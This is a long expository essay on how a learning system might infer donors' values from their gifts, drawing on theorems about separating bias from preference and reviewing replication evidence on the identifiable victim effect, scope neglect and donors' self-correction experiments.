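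Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. In nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for any reward function there is another that predicts the same behaviour from the biased person but makes a different policy optimal under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two kinds of discounting agree about the first step. The result holds even if the learner has unlimited data and the correct model of the bias.

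Changing the environment can still help in the example. If the donor had to wait two days before deciding, the later values would count for a third. Opening the letter would then be worth −1 to Vera and about −0.33 to Edith, so Vera would bin it more often. But this works only because the learner is given exactly how they discount. If it also has to infer the planner, it can fit any new observation by changing the planner, and the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains after any number of environments.

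### When the model of the mistake is known

Benkert and Netzer (2015) show in *Informational Requirements of Nudging* that if behaviour can't reveal the planner, help from psychologists may not be enough either. They suppose that a researcher knows exactly how a person's mistakes arise and can observe her choices in every frame.

In one of their examples, here applied to charities, a donor accepts the first option that is good enough. She truly ranks four charities C, A, B, D and considers the top two good enough. A leaflet lists them alphabetically, so she gives to A whenever it appears, even if C appears too, and her choices look like those of someone who ranks them A, C, B, D. A researcher who knows how she chooses can infer that she prefers both A and C to B, and B to D. If the leaflet lists the charities in reverse, she picks C over A. She always picks whichever of the two comes first,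 so her choices can't reveal which she prefers, whatever the order of the list.

A small change to the model makes the problem solvable. Suppose instead that a website shows two charities on its first page and two on its second, and the donor turns to the second only if neither charity on the first is accepting donations. On each page she picks the one she prefers. If A and B are on the first page, her choices show that she prefers A to B and C to D. If A and D are there, her choices show that she prefers A to D and C to B. These two frames show that A and C are her two favourites, and a third with both on the first page would show which she likes better. In other models, the number of frames a researcher may need grows with the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four charities and over 3.6 million for ten.

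Benkert and Netzer generalise the leaflet example to people with limited sensitivity, who can't distinguish between options that are close in value and so choose according to the frame. Psychophysical numbing might work like this. If 1,000 deaths and 2,000 deaths feel the same to a donor, her choice between preventing one or the other may depend entirely on the leaflet, and even with a perfect theory of numbing, we couldn't recover a preference for saving the larger group. A donor who responds slightly to numbers is easier to study, because her choices at least reveal which group she would rather save.

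In practice, researchers don't know the model either. Goldin and Reck point out that rival models of a mistake are often hard to tell apart by observation but lead to different conclusions about what people prefer.

### Choices and the situations behind them

Even if donors made no mistakes, their choices wouldn't reveal which situations are good for them, as Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) show in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. Norma's guilt was one example. In general, any pattern of fully rational choices is compatible with any situation being the one that makes a person happiest.

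Their most extreme example is a woman who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. She always chooses cake when she can, because choosing death would make her least happy of all. As with Norma, letting her choose between situations doesn't help. Her choices don't rule out this description of her. We rule it out by common sense, as we do the Ruth who hates children.

Common sense is less helpful for separating bias from value when the choices involve money. Most people in experiments would rather take 11 dollars and let a stranger have 25 than have both receive 10. A learner would infer that they don't mind the stranger's larger share. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that these people might be happier with 10 dollars each but unwilling to choose that, because hurting the stranger would feel worse than coming out behind. In their utility function, one formula determines everything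 a person does and an unrelated formula determines how well off she is. Anyone inferring a welfare weight from her gifts has to decide which formula contains it.

They propose adding other evidence, such as reported happiness, and comparing everyone in one situation with everyone in another. They cite a study by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that likely smokers were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. A similar study could test whether people are happier in towns where charities aren't allowed to knock on doors. Researchers wouldn't need to settle whether the donors were making a mistake. But the study would measure the donors' welfare and wouldn't show how much they value the children their money treats.

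### How people manage anyway

People infer one another's values every day, and often agree. When someone puts salt in her coffee and grimaces, everyone at the table concludes that she wanted sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and mistakes that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, because their theorems apply to people as much as to machines. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set would let a learner infer the rest from data.

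Kőszegi and Rabin are even more optimistic. They think the necessary assumptions are often too modest to worry about, such as the one in their coin example that people prefer more money to less. They admit a fully rational story can always reproduce the same behaviour and even the same conclusions about welfare. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts which bets people will take next, whereas the rational story can only be fitted to bets after people make them.

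Poor predictions are a good reason to reject a theory, but we can't use predictions to choose between decompositions of behaviour into a planner and a reward function. If a model predicts Ruth's next gift, reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward function produces another model that predicts the same gift.

Evidence about how a person decides may separate bias from value better than behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, with a hand so strong that Bob can beat it only with four tens. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging her chances by his confidence. Her call fits both explanations. If we could read the procedure she uses to decide, we could see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from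 Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But we would first have to know what the parts of that procedure represent, which is far harder in a brain than in a computer program.

Benkert and Netzer suggest eye-tracking as a practical source of such evidence. If Ruth never looked at the number 1,000, this would support the account in which she ignores it. But she might also skip the number because she doesn't care about it.

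The appeal to shared assumptions is weakest where donors' values are in dispute. People who have thought hard about scope neglect and the identifiable victim effect disagree about which parts of them are mistakes, so whoever builds a system to infer welfare weights can't rely on consensus and has to choose which parts to treat as bias.

### Assumptions for donations

The table lists some assumptions a builder could choose and what each would settle about Ruth.

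| Assumption | What it settles | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors would rather more children were treated than fewer | Excludes the indifferent and negated accounts | Hardly anyone, though it may be false of a donor moved only by warm glow |
| Donors act on their values apart from random error | Selects the face-value account, with a weight of $10 for the named child and half a cent for each of the others | Anyone who thinks that names or large numbers distort giving |
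| Every person has equal weight | Makes the thousand count 1,000 times as much as the named child | People who think a donor may favour those she feels close to |
| Feelings are accurate for small numbers, such as one named child | Sets the named child's weight at $10 | Anyone who thinks that a story about one child exaggerates a donor's concern |
| Feelings are accurate for large groups | Sets each unnamed child's weight at half a cent | Psychologists who think that statistics numb people |
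| A choice reveals a preference if the donor makes it in every frame | Nothing, until someone shows Ruth the same programs in other frames | Anyone who thinks that a bias can be present in every frame |

The first assumption is easy to accept and rules out the accounts that make the theorems seem alarming. But it doesn't decide between the face-value and bias-aware accounts, and the three views disagree about that choice.

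Assuming equal weight does decide between them, and a foundation with a fixed budget for treating children may need nothing else to choose to fund the thousand. But it would have learned nothing from Ruth's gifts about how to compare the children, because the answer came entirely from the assumption. A builder might defend equal weight by claiming that Ruth believes in it, or that it is a moral principle that should apply whatever she believes. Ruth's own view of her gifts would be evidence for the first claim, but someone who makes the second could disregard it.

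The builder also needs a reference point to decide how much of Ruth's money should go to children at all. If her feelings are accurate for the named child, every child has a weight of 10 dollars, and if they are accurate for the crowd, every child has a weight of half a cent. The builder could avoid this choice by learning her biases from tasks where researchers know what she wants, but only if she has the same biases when she gives.

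Some economists would reject the whole list, since they doubt that people have latent preferences to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that reconstructing such preferences implicitly splits a person in two, with a rational agent inside. Dold and Schubert (2018) would also drop that picture, and describe a single self that continually learns new preferences and reflects on them. If they are right, Ruth may have had no settled weight behind her 10 dollars for a learner to recover. She may form one only when someone shows her both gifts together and she has to decide what to make of them.

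## How reliable the donor patterns are

Ruth, the invented donor, gives exactly twice as much when a child has a name. To correct for bias in real donors' gifts, a learner has to know how much a name or a large number changes what they give. Published estimates of the name's effect range from more than doubling gifts to not changing them.

### The founding experiments

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars to fill in a survey about technology. They then gave each person a letter about hunger in Africa and an envelope for privately donating any part of the five dollars to Save the Children.

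Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and said the donation would go to her. Others listed figures, such as the three million children in Malawi affected by food shortages. In the first study, which had 121 participants in all, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures. In the third, which had 159, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14. If the name were the only difference between the letters, the multiplier m in the second view's illustrative model would be 2.4 in the first study and 2.1 in the third.

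But the letters differed in several other ways. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's letter had a picture and explained how the money would help. It told a story and was only about a child, while the other letter listed facts in bullet points and included adults. The other letter also described millions of people instead of one, so the gap mixes the effect of a name with the effect of the number of people.

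Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The identified victim effect*, separated the effect of identifying victims from the effect of their number. In their second study, just over 100 students at the Hebrew University read about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on an expensive drug. Half the students saw names, ages and photographs. Students offered the most for the single identified child, and identifying the eight children made essentially no difference. The students only said what they would give, but a third study with real money had similar results. On this evidence, m is above 1 for one victim and about 1 for eight.

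Small and Loewenstein tested a much smaller change in 2003. They asked people to donate towards a house for a poor family through the charity Habitat for Humanity. Some read that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected", but nobody learned which family it was. People gave more when the family had already been chosen. This is a cleaner test than the letters about Africa, because a better story or photograph could not explain the difference. The result also suggests that donors can respond to a victim as identified without knowing a name or seeing a face.

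### Gifts after a moment's thought

Small and colleagues also tested whether thinking about the pattern changes how much donors give. In the first study, half the participants read a short lesson before the letter, explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and received over $700,000. The average gift for Rokia was $1.36 among participants who read the lesson, compared with $2.83 among those who didn't. Among participants shown statistics, the lesson made little difference, with average gifts of $1.26 with it and $1.17 without it.

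Less direct methods had the same effect. In the third study, people who saw the figures together with Rokia's story gave $1.43. In the fourth, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". They gave Rokia $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, but gave about $1.50 in response to the figures either way.

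Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were about to give Rokia too much. To check, Small and colleagues gave 99 people one of two versions of it, saying either that people react more to individuals or that they react less to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference. But each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of less than a dollar.

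A learner looking for a reference point might conclude that thoughtful donors give about $1.30 in both cases, so the name had inflated the gifts. Small and colleagues are more careful. They say that no value of a life is correct, so the only bias is that people care inconsistently, and they interpret the lower gifts as a loss of sympathy. Both readings assume that a name raises gifts, and if it doesn't, there is no such effect for the lesson to remove.

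### Why early estimates tend to be too large

The first study had about 30 people in each group, and gifts had a standard deviation of roughly two dollars. At that size, a difference has to exceed about one dollar to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 20 cents, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it at least fivefold. If journals mostly publish significant results, which is called publication bias, the average published effect will also be too high.

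In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. On the Pennsylvania gifts, a correlation of that size would raise a gift of $1.17 by about 20 cents, a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2.4 in the first study. The three largest experiments in their collection found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of .004.

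Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same experiments with methods that allow for missing results. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reanalysis showed moderate evidence of publication bias, and that the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did. The corrected correlation was .002, with an interval from 0 to .004, which is worth less than two cents on a Pennsylvania gift. The correction depends on a model of which results stayed unpublished, so the narrow interval probably understates the uncertainty. New experiments don't have this problem if researchers publish them whatever the result.

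### Repeating the experiments

Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Rokia, using hypothetical donations. FORRT's replication atlas lists the attempt as failed on its page for *Sympathy and callousness*. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in gifts that the type of victim explains once other factors are set aside, was .000 (95 percent interval .000 to .003), compared with .06 in the original study. This result is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the original. But the interval's upper limit of .003 corresponds to a correlation of about .055, so the replication alone can't exclude the small effect that Lee and Feeley estimated.

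Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 1,835 Americans recruited online. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and imagined giving part of a five-dollar payment. Neither the number of children, nor their identification, nor the combination of the two made a detectable difference.

Majumder and colleagues added versions in which the identified children were American or Russian. Participants offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less for Russian children than for American ones. They also offered less for Russian children than for children they knew nothing about. If that result is right, the multiplier m is below 1 for some victims, and a learner that uses the same m for every name would correct some gifts in the wrong direction.

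Hart and colleagues removed most of the differences between the two letters in the Pennsylvania studies. In their second experiment, 1,085 people read almost the same text about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Neither the subject of the text nor the picture made a difference to how much they pledged. Their first experiment, with 924 participants, compared one named mother, five named mothers, statistics about millions, and statistics together with one mother, and also found no differences. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that even these samples could have missed an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's.

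### Promises and real money

The original gifts to Rokia were real, but Maier and colleagues and Majumder and colleagues asked about hypothetical ones. Participants in Hart and colleagues' experiments pledged part of a 50-dollar prize that they would probably never win. A defender of the effect could argue that a photograph moves people only when they are giving their own money.

Hypothetical gifts can't be the whole explanation, because Kogut and Ritov's second study also used them and found the effect that Majumder and colleagues failed to find. Some studies with real money have also found no effect. Hart and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lesner and Rasmussen sent real fundraising letters about either an identified victim or statistics and found no difference in the response.

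Hypothetical gifts cause a measurement problem. The Pennsylvania participants gave between $1.00 and $2.83 of their five dollars, depending on the study and the letter, while Majumder and colleagues' participants offered about three hypothetical dollars in every version. As in the bird survey, a uniform overstatement would cancel out of the ratio. But about 36 percent of one group offered the full five dollars, and a photograph couldn't have raised those answers. Kogut and Ritov, by contrast, let people name any amount. The five-dollar limit may have hidden a small effect, though it's unlikely to have hidden one that doubles gifts.

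A broader review of the field reached a similar conclusion. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam that had not yet been peer reviewed. They found that fewer than 1 percent of publications on giving were replications, and that about 60 percent of those reached the same conclusion as the original. The identifiable victim effect was one of the findings that failed to replicate, both in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. They also ran an automated check of the statistics in published papers. In 13 percent of the papers they could check, an error changed whether a result was significant, and 70 percent of those errors favoured the researchers' hypothesis.

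Publication bias may also affect the replications. *Eight Mechanisms, Seventeen Years Later* (Bekkers, 2024) reported a preliminary count in which 63 percent of published replications supported the original finding, compared with 47 percent of unpublished ones. The 2026 paper found no such difference. Any such bias would make the published record too favourable to the original findings, so it can't explain why the identifiable victim effect failed to replicate.

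The average may also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide*, a preprint, analyses an online game in which 257,000 people chose whom to help. The effect of identifying a victim varied widely between scenarios, and the effects in the game often reversed. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences*, warns that the players were young, self-selected and probably more interested in charity than most people. Only 941 sessions offered a chance of real rewards. He recommends comparing those sessions with the rest, which would show whether people chose differently when real rewards were possible.

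### Flat gifts are better established

An experiment that finds no identifiable victim effect can still be evidence of scope neglect. In Majumder and colleagues' scenario, the same 500,000 dollars would save either one child or eight, yet people offered about the same amount in both cases. If they had valued saving the children in proportion to their number, they should have offered far more for the eight.

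Its results give a rough estimate of γ, the exponent that measures how strongly gifts respond to the number helped. The published interval allows average offers for one child and for eight to differ by at most about 40 cents in either direction. Since average offers were near three dollars, γ is between about −0.07 and 0.07. Offers were capped, so this range is somewhat too narrow, but γ was only 0.02 in the bird survey, where people could name any sum.

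Hart and colleagues' comparison of Rokia with girls across Kenya is harder to interpret because the name and the number changed together, as they did in the letter and the leaflet. Equal pledges could mean that neither had an effect, or that the name added as much as the larger number did. Majumder and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the two separately.

Some psychologists believe that γ is negative, so that people give less as the group grows. They call this compassion fade. *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt et al., 2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that when there were more victims, people said they would help less and did help less. They also expected helping to feel less good and to have less impact. The effect on empathic concern was not significant.

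The lower expected impact fits the first view's point that a smaller gift may reflect a belief rather than a lower weight. The meta-analysis is also weaker evidence for a negative γ than its size suggests. According to Lake, Bekkers and colleagues warn that averages of published studies tend to overstate effects. Bekkers also says that more recent scholarship has reached very different conclusions from Butts and colleagues and from Lee and Feeley.

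### When donors can compare

Butts and colleagues left out studies in which people saw groups of different sizes together, where donors often respond to numbers. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, cites an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues on saving 100 or 200 polar bears. People who saw only one of the two offers were willing to give the same amount whichever one they saw. People who saw both were willing to give twice as much for 200. So γ was 0 in one presentation and 1 in the other, at least for a doubling. On the third view, the range of acceptable weights therefore includes γ = 1, which counts every bear equally.

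Other comparisons have had weaker effects. When Kogut and Ritov let people give to a single child, a group or both, the child and the group received similar amounts, and people gave less in total than those who saw only one appeal. Garinther and colleagues, whom Meier also cites, found that donors gave more to larger groups when they saw several requests, whether at once or one after another.

Meier looked for the same pattern in real donations, using more than 60,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many campaigns in a grid. Among campaigns in the same category with similar descriptions, those with more people in the main picture raised at least as much money as the others, and more in some of his analyses. This counts against compassion fade on that site. But we can infer little from it about the weight per person, because the number of people in a picture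 may not match the number the money will help. Campaigns with group pictures may also differ in ways the descriptions don't show, such as how many friends the organisers have.

### How much response is enough

Researchers who use surveys to value nature have disagreed about what counts as an adequate response to numbers. In 1993, a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow said that answers should respond adequately to the scale of the damage. The agency then proposed testing whether the response was statistically detectable. Several panel members objected that the response should also be plausible in size.

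The bird survey shows how much these standards differ. Suppose the true averages for 2,000 and 200,000 birds differ by 8 dollars. Given how widely the answers varied, a survey with about 6,300 people per version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If it did, it would pass the agency's test with a γ of 0.02. A larger sample makes the test easier to pass without changing how much people care about the number of birds.

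People have limited budgets and may reasonably care less about each additional bird, so their answers need not be proportional to the number of birds saved. Economists have therefore proposed an *adding-up test*. One group says what it would pay to save 2,000 birds. A second group learns that those birds are already safe and says what it would pay to save another 18,000. A third says what it would pay to save all 20,000. Apart from a small adjustment for money already spent, the first two amounts should add up to the third. If people offer 80 dollars for any rescue, whatever its size, their answers fail the test because the first two amounts total 160 dollars, twice the third.

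Donors can pass this test even if their concern grows slowly with the number of birds, as it does for the altruist with a logarithmic utility function. They fail only if no stable concern for the birds could explain their answers. The test can't establish how fast concern ought to grow, but a learner could use it to find out whether a γ of 0.02 comes from consistent donors who care little about additional birds or from people who answer each question as if it were the only one.

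### Overhead, spreading and local recipients

Other donor habits also affect the weights a learner infers from gifts, and some have replicated better than the identifiable victim effect. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four studies by Baron and Szymanska with 1,403 participants in the United States. As in the original, people preferred charities with low overhead and low past costs, spread their money over several projects, and gave more to local children than to foreign ones. The original studies also found that people would rather give voluntarily than through taxes. However, Espinosa (2024), in *Understanding biases and heuristics in charity donations*, notes that Chan and Feldman's further analyses raised doubts about whether the questions had measured this preference.

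A preference for low overhead can look like a preference for certain patients. Suppose two clinics each treat ten patients for 1,000 dollars, but the first spends 300 dollars of this on administration and the second spends 50. A donor who always chooses the second clinic does not help more patients. A learner given only the cost per patient would infer that she gives that clinic's patients more weight.

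Spreading donations across charities causes a similar error. If clinic A treats two patients for every 100 dollars and clinic B treats one, a donor who wants to treat as many patients as possible should give only to A. Suppose she gives half to each. A learner that models her concern as proportional to the number treated can fit this split only if the last dollar does equal good at both clinics, so it gives a patient at B twice the weight of a patient at A. If her concern for each clinic's patients instead grows logarithmically with the number treated, the equal split implies that the two groups matter equally to her. She may also have split the money to be fair to the charities, without thinking about patients at all.

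The strength of these habits is uncertain. Amanda Geiser, who reviewed the replication, noted that participants split their money between high- and low-overhead charities much more evenly in the third study than in the first two. The third study used a different answer scale and specified how much money remained after overhead, and either change could explain the difference. She also questioned whether spreading donations was a mistake in one scenario. Participants could fund five projects, each with a 70 percent chance of success, or one with a 75 percent chance. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 0.24 percent, compared with 25 percent for the single project. A donor who wants to be sure of achieving something could sensibly choose the five.

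The other reviewer, Jonathan Berman, worried that some participants had misread the overhead question and thought that saving lives took a fixed amount of money after overhead. On that reading, the charity with lower overhead would save more lives. He suggested looking separately at people who understood what each gift would achieve.

A preference for local recipients is the hardest of these habits to call a bias, because many people believe they owe more to those close to them. The preference also doesn't appear in every measure. In Hart and colleagues' first experiment, Americans felt more for American mothers than for Kenyan ones and were more willing to volunteer and to support government help for them, but they didn't pledge significantly more money.

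### Starting values for a learner

The evidence rules out some assumptions but is too mixed to determine most of the numbers. A cautious learner could start from the values below and revise them when it has data on its own donors.

| Pattern | Starting assumption | How much it may vary |
|---|---|---|
| A name or photograph | m between 1 and 1.2 | Above 2 in Small and colleagues' studies, below 1 for the Russian children in Majumder and colleagues' |
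| The number of victims, when donors see one appeal | γ close to 0 | Below 0 according to Butts and colleagues |
| The number of victims, when donors can compare appeals | γ between 0 and 1 | From equal gifts to one child and a group, to twice as much for twice as many polar bears |
| Low overhead and spreading | Donors favour both, by an unknown amount | Depends on the scale, the wording and what donors believe their money will achieve |
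| Local recipients | Donors often favour them, by an unknown amount | Clearer in feelings and volunteering than in pledges |

Given the first row, it is risky to apply a correction taken from the founding experiments, because a learner that halved every gift to a named child would often be removing an effect that isn't there. The pattern in the second row is fairly dependable, but even a reliable γ of 0 doesn't show whether donors want their gifts to be flat.

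A charity could measure m for its own donors by randomly sending them one of two versions of a letter. Both would have the same story, use of the money and number of children, but only one would include names. If gifts vary as much as they did in Pennsylvania, the charity would need about 1,600 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a 20-cent difference, compared with the roughly 30 that Small and colleagues had.

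## Whether donors regard the patterns as mistakes

A charity that finds its donors give the same to treat ten children as to treat a thousand could show them both sums and ask what they think. If most donors then changed their gifts, that would be a reason to call the flat giving a bias, while if most kept them, that would be a reason to call it a value. Neither would be proof, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems also apply to reconsidered choices. But a builder who has to make some normative assumption may find it easier to defend what donors endorse on reflection than a preference of her own.

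### Letting people correct their own choices

The best test of this kind, *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022), used lotteries to study six axioms, which are rules of consistent choice that economists often assume but people often break. One is transitivity: someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck call breaking a rule a mistake if the person would stop once she understood the rule and what her choices implied.

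Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. They then chose among actual lotteries in 33 problems, which the experimenters had picked because people tend to break the axioms in them. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had picked and her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

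Participants might have picked rules to please the experimenters or to save effort. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. On average, about 85 percent of participants picked an axiom and about 10 percent picked its opposite. Yet people who had picked an axiom still broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who hadn't, a difference that could be chance.

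| | Left the conflict alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Made other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposites (124 conflicts) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict between a lottery choice and an axiom, they usually changed the choice and kept the axiom. When the conflict was with the opposite of an axiom, they more often dropped that opposite rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore count the 47 percent as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

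The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. The most popular axiom, *first-order stochastic dominance*, requires choosing a lottery that offers a better chance of beating any given prize. Participants corrected their choices in only 29 percent of conflicts with this axiom, compared with 79 percent for the rule that someone who chooses A over B once should do so again. They may have stood by their choices, or they may not have seen what was wrong with them. Some were probably tired, since in a version where it cost a dollar to choose for oneself, people left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last. A learner that treats every unrevised choice as endorsed will therefore mistake some fatigue and confusion for values.

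A follow-up with 500 people online gives more reason for caution. It tested only the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Participants changed their choices to fit this axiom in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent too. If people are as willing to follow a senseless rule as a sensible one, their revisions reveal little about what they value. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that the online participants paid less attention, which could also be a problem for a charity, since it would probably have to reach its donors online. They also found that people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while those with higher scores did each about equally often.

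### The same experiment with gifts

One rule for donors could be to send money to whichever program treats more children for the same amount. The opposite rule would send it to the program that treats fewer. Donors would decide whether each rule should determine where a real 20 dollars goes. They would then receive ordinary appeals over several weeks and, at the end, see where their gifts had broken the rules they picked.

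Nora would have many conflicts to look at, since she usually chose the photographed child over the ten others. If she had picked the first rule and now moved those gifts to the ten, the learner would have good reason to prefer the decomposition in which photographs bias her planner. If she dropped the rule, the photographed child may really matter more to her. If she did neither, the learner should conclude very little.

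The experiment could also supply a reference point, which gifts alone can't. Suppose Ruth gives 10 dollars for a named child and 5 for an unnamed child with the same illness, and has chosen a rule that a name should make no difference. She can follow the rule by lowering the 10, raising the 5, or choosing an amount in between, and her choice is evidence about which gift was closer to her values. The experimenter must let her change either amount and vary which one is shown first, because otherwise the presentation may determine her choice.

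Rules about numbers are harder to write. Most people can't afford to "give ten times as much for ten times as many children", so a donor might reject that rule for this reason alone. A comparison that costs her nothing extra would avoid the problem. Taken at face value, the bird survey implies that people value a hundred separate rescues of 1,000 birds each far more than one rescue of 200,000. An experimenter could ask the same people whether they would rather save 100,000 birds in a hundred places or 200,000 in one. Anyone who prefers to save the 200,000 has rejected the face-value weights but hasn't necessarily endorsed equal weight for every bird, because someone whose concern grows slowly with the total would make the same choice.

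The experiment should also let donors revise gifts that already fit their rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck left this out to avoid tiring people, so they can't tell how many revisions people made simply because they were asked.

### Seeing the groups together

Experiments on giving have so far tested parts of this design. The most common approach is to compare separate evaluation, where each person sees one option, with joint evaluation, where each person sees several. *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (Berman, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier research in which people chose the option that does more good far more often when they could compare outcomes directly. On this account, people are "distorted altruists" who want to do the most good but fall back on their feelings when they have nothing to compare.

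The polar bear experiment fits this account well. Kogut and Ritov's donors fit it less well, because comparing one child with a group removed their preference for the single child but didn't lead them to count every child equally.

In *Unit Asking* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues introduced a simpler way to prompt a comparison. The donor first says how much she would hypothetically give to help one person, then decides how much to give for the whole group. In one experiment, a kindergarten principal wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor pupils. Separate groups offered roughly 15 dollars for one child and 18 dollars for all 20, but people who first named a sum for one child offered much more for the 20. Hsee and colleagues conclude that donors ignore the number at first and become consistent once they have a sum for one child in mind. According to the Association for Psychological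 Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, the method raised gifts by more than 500 percent when 101 wealthy business students were asked to support the research of 70 doctoral students.

*A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* (Simmons, 2013) repeated the kindergarten experiment twice with larger groups. Unit asking raised offers by 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original, and only the second increase was clearly significant. Participants also offered more for twenty children than for one even when each person saw only one of the two questions, so they weren't ignoring the number to begin with.

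If unit asking makes donors take the number of recipients into account, they should give more to larger groups. Maximilian Maier and colleagues tested this in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), along with a version that asks about progressively larger groups until it reaches the full number. In four studies with 2,045 participants, they found no evidence that people offered more when the full group was larger. Each version seemed to raise offers by a fixed amount, whatever the group's size.

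This matters for a learner that estimates γ, the exponent that measures how strongly gifts respond to the number of recipients. Suppose a donor says she would give 5 dollars for one child and then gives 20 for a group of twenty. Her γ appears to be about 0.46. If she would also have given 20 dollars for a group of two hundred, comparing that gift with the gift for one child gives a γ of 0.26, and comparing it with the gift for twenty gives 0. She may have given more for the group because she noticed that it should get more than one child, or because she didn't want to look mean beside her first answer, but she didn't scale her gift by the number of children.

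Maier and colleagues did find sensitivity to numbers in a fifth study, with 537 participants, which used contingent valuation instead of donations. The answers rose with the number regardless of how the researchers asked the question. People may distinguish between what a rescue is worth and what they personally ought to contribute to it. If so, someone who gives the same amount whatever the number can still value larger rescues more, and a learner should ask about worth. However, the flat answers about birds also came from a contingent valuation survey, so changing the type of question isn't always enough.

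### Charity as a matter of taste

All these comparisons involve one kind of victim. Donors more often choose between causes, and Berman and colleagues found that many people see nothing wrong with following their feelings when they do. They asked 126 people how one should make various decisions and scored the answers from 1 to 7, with higher scores for relying on personal taste. Choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74). Only choosing a piece of art scored higher, at 5.68. Choosing an investment scored 3.74, and choosing a medical treatment scored 3.42.

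In their next study, 404 people read about Mary, who was choosing between two charities. The first could use $100 to give five children in Africa micronutrients for a month, and the second could use it to give one homeless person in Mary's community two hours of job training. Participants said where Mary should donate and which charity would do the greatest good for the greatest number, on scales from 1 (definitely the local charity) to 7 (definitely the African one).

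| What Mary feels attached to | Where she should donate | Which does the greatest good |
|---|---|---|
| Her local community | 3.00 | 4.55 |
| People in distant countries | 5.26 | 5.59 |

When Mary felt attached to her community, participants on average told her to give locally, although they leaned slightly towards the African charity as the one that would do more good. Their average rating of 4.55 is close to the midpoint of 4, so many of them weren't convinced. The effectiveness ratings also differ by a full point between the two rows, even though the charities are identical, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large given the published spreads. Mary's feelings apparently influenced what participants believed her money would achieve, so some of their apparent endorsement of taste over effectiveness may rest on a mistaken belief.

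In *The many obstacles to effective giving* (2020), Lucius Caviola and colleagues point out that if people give ineffectively because of personal preferences, telling them how to give effectively shouldn't change what they do. A donor who switches after learning the facts was at least partly misinformed. If a donor understands the facts and still gives locally, it is harder to argue that she is making a mistake by her own standards.

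People don't treat every use of money this way. Berman and colleagues found that participants relied much more on figures about outcomes when they chose an investment or allocated aid on behalf of an organisation. According to a press release from NYU Stern, people also use these figures when they choose between charities that support the same cause. So donors seem to treat the choice of cause as a matter of taste but care about results within it. A learner that follows this distinction would not correct a donor's attachment to local hospitals, but it would have more reason to treat her choice of one patient over ten with the same illness at the same hospital as a mistake.

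A donor might expect a system that gives on her behalf to put results above feelings, as an aid official would, or to follow her taste, as a friend buying her a present would. The finding about organisations doesn't show which she would want, because the participants who allocated aid were acting for an organisation, while the system would act only for her.

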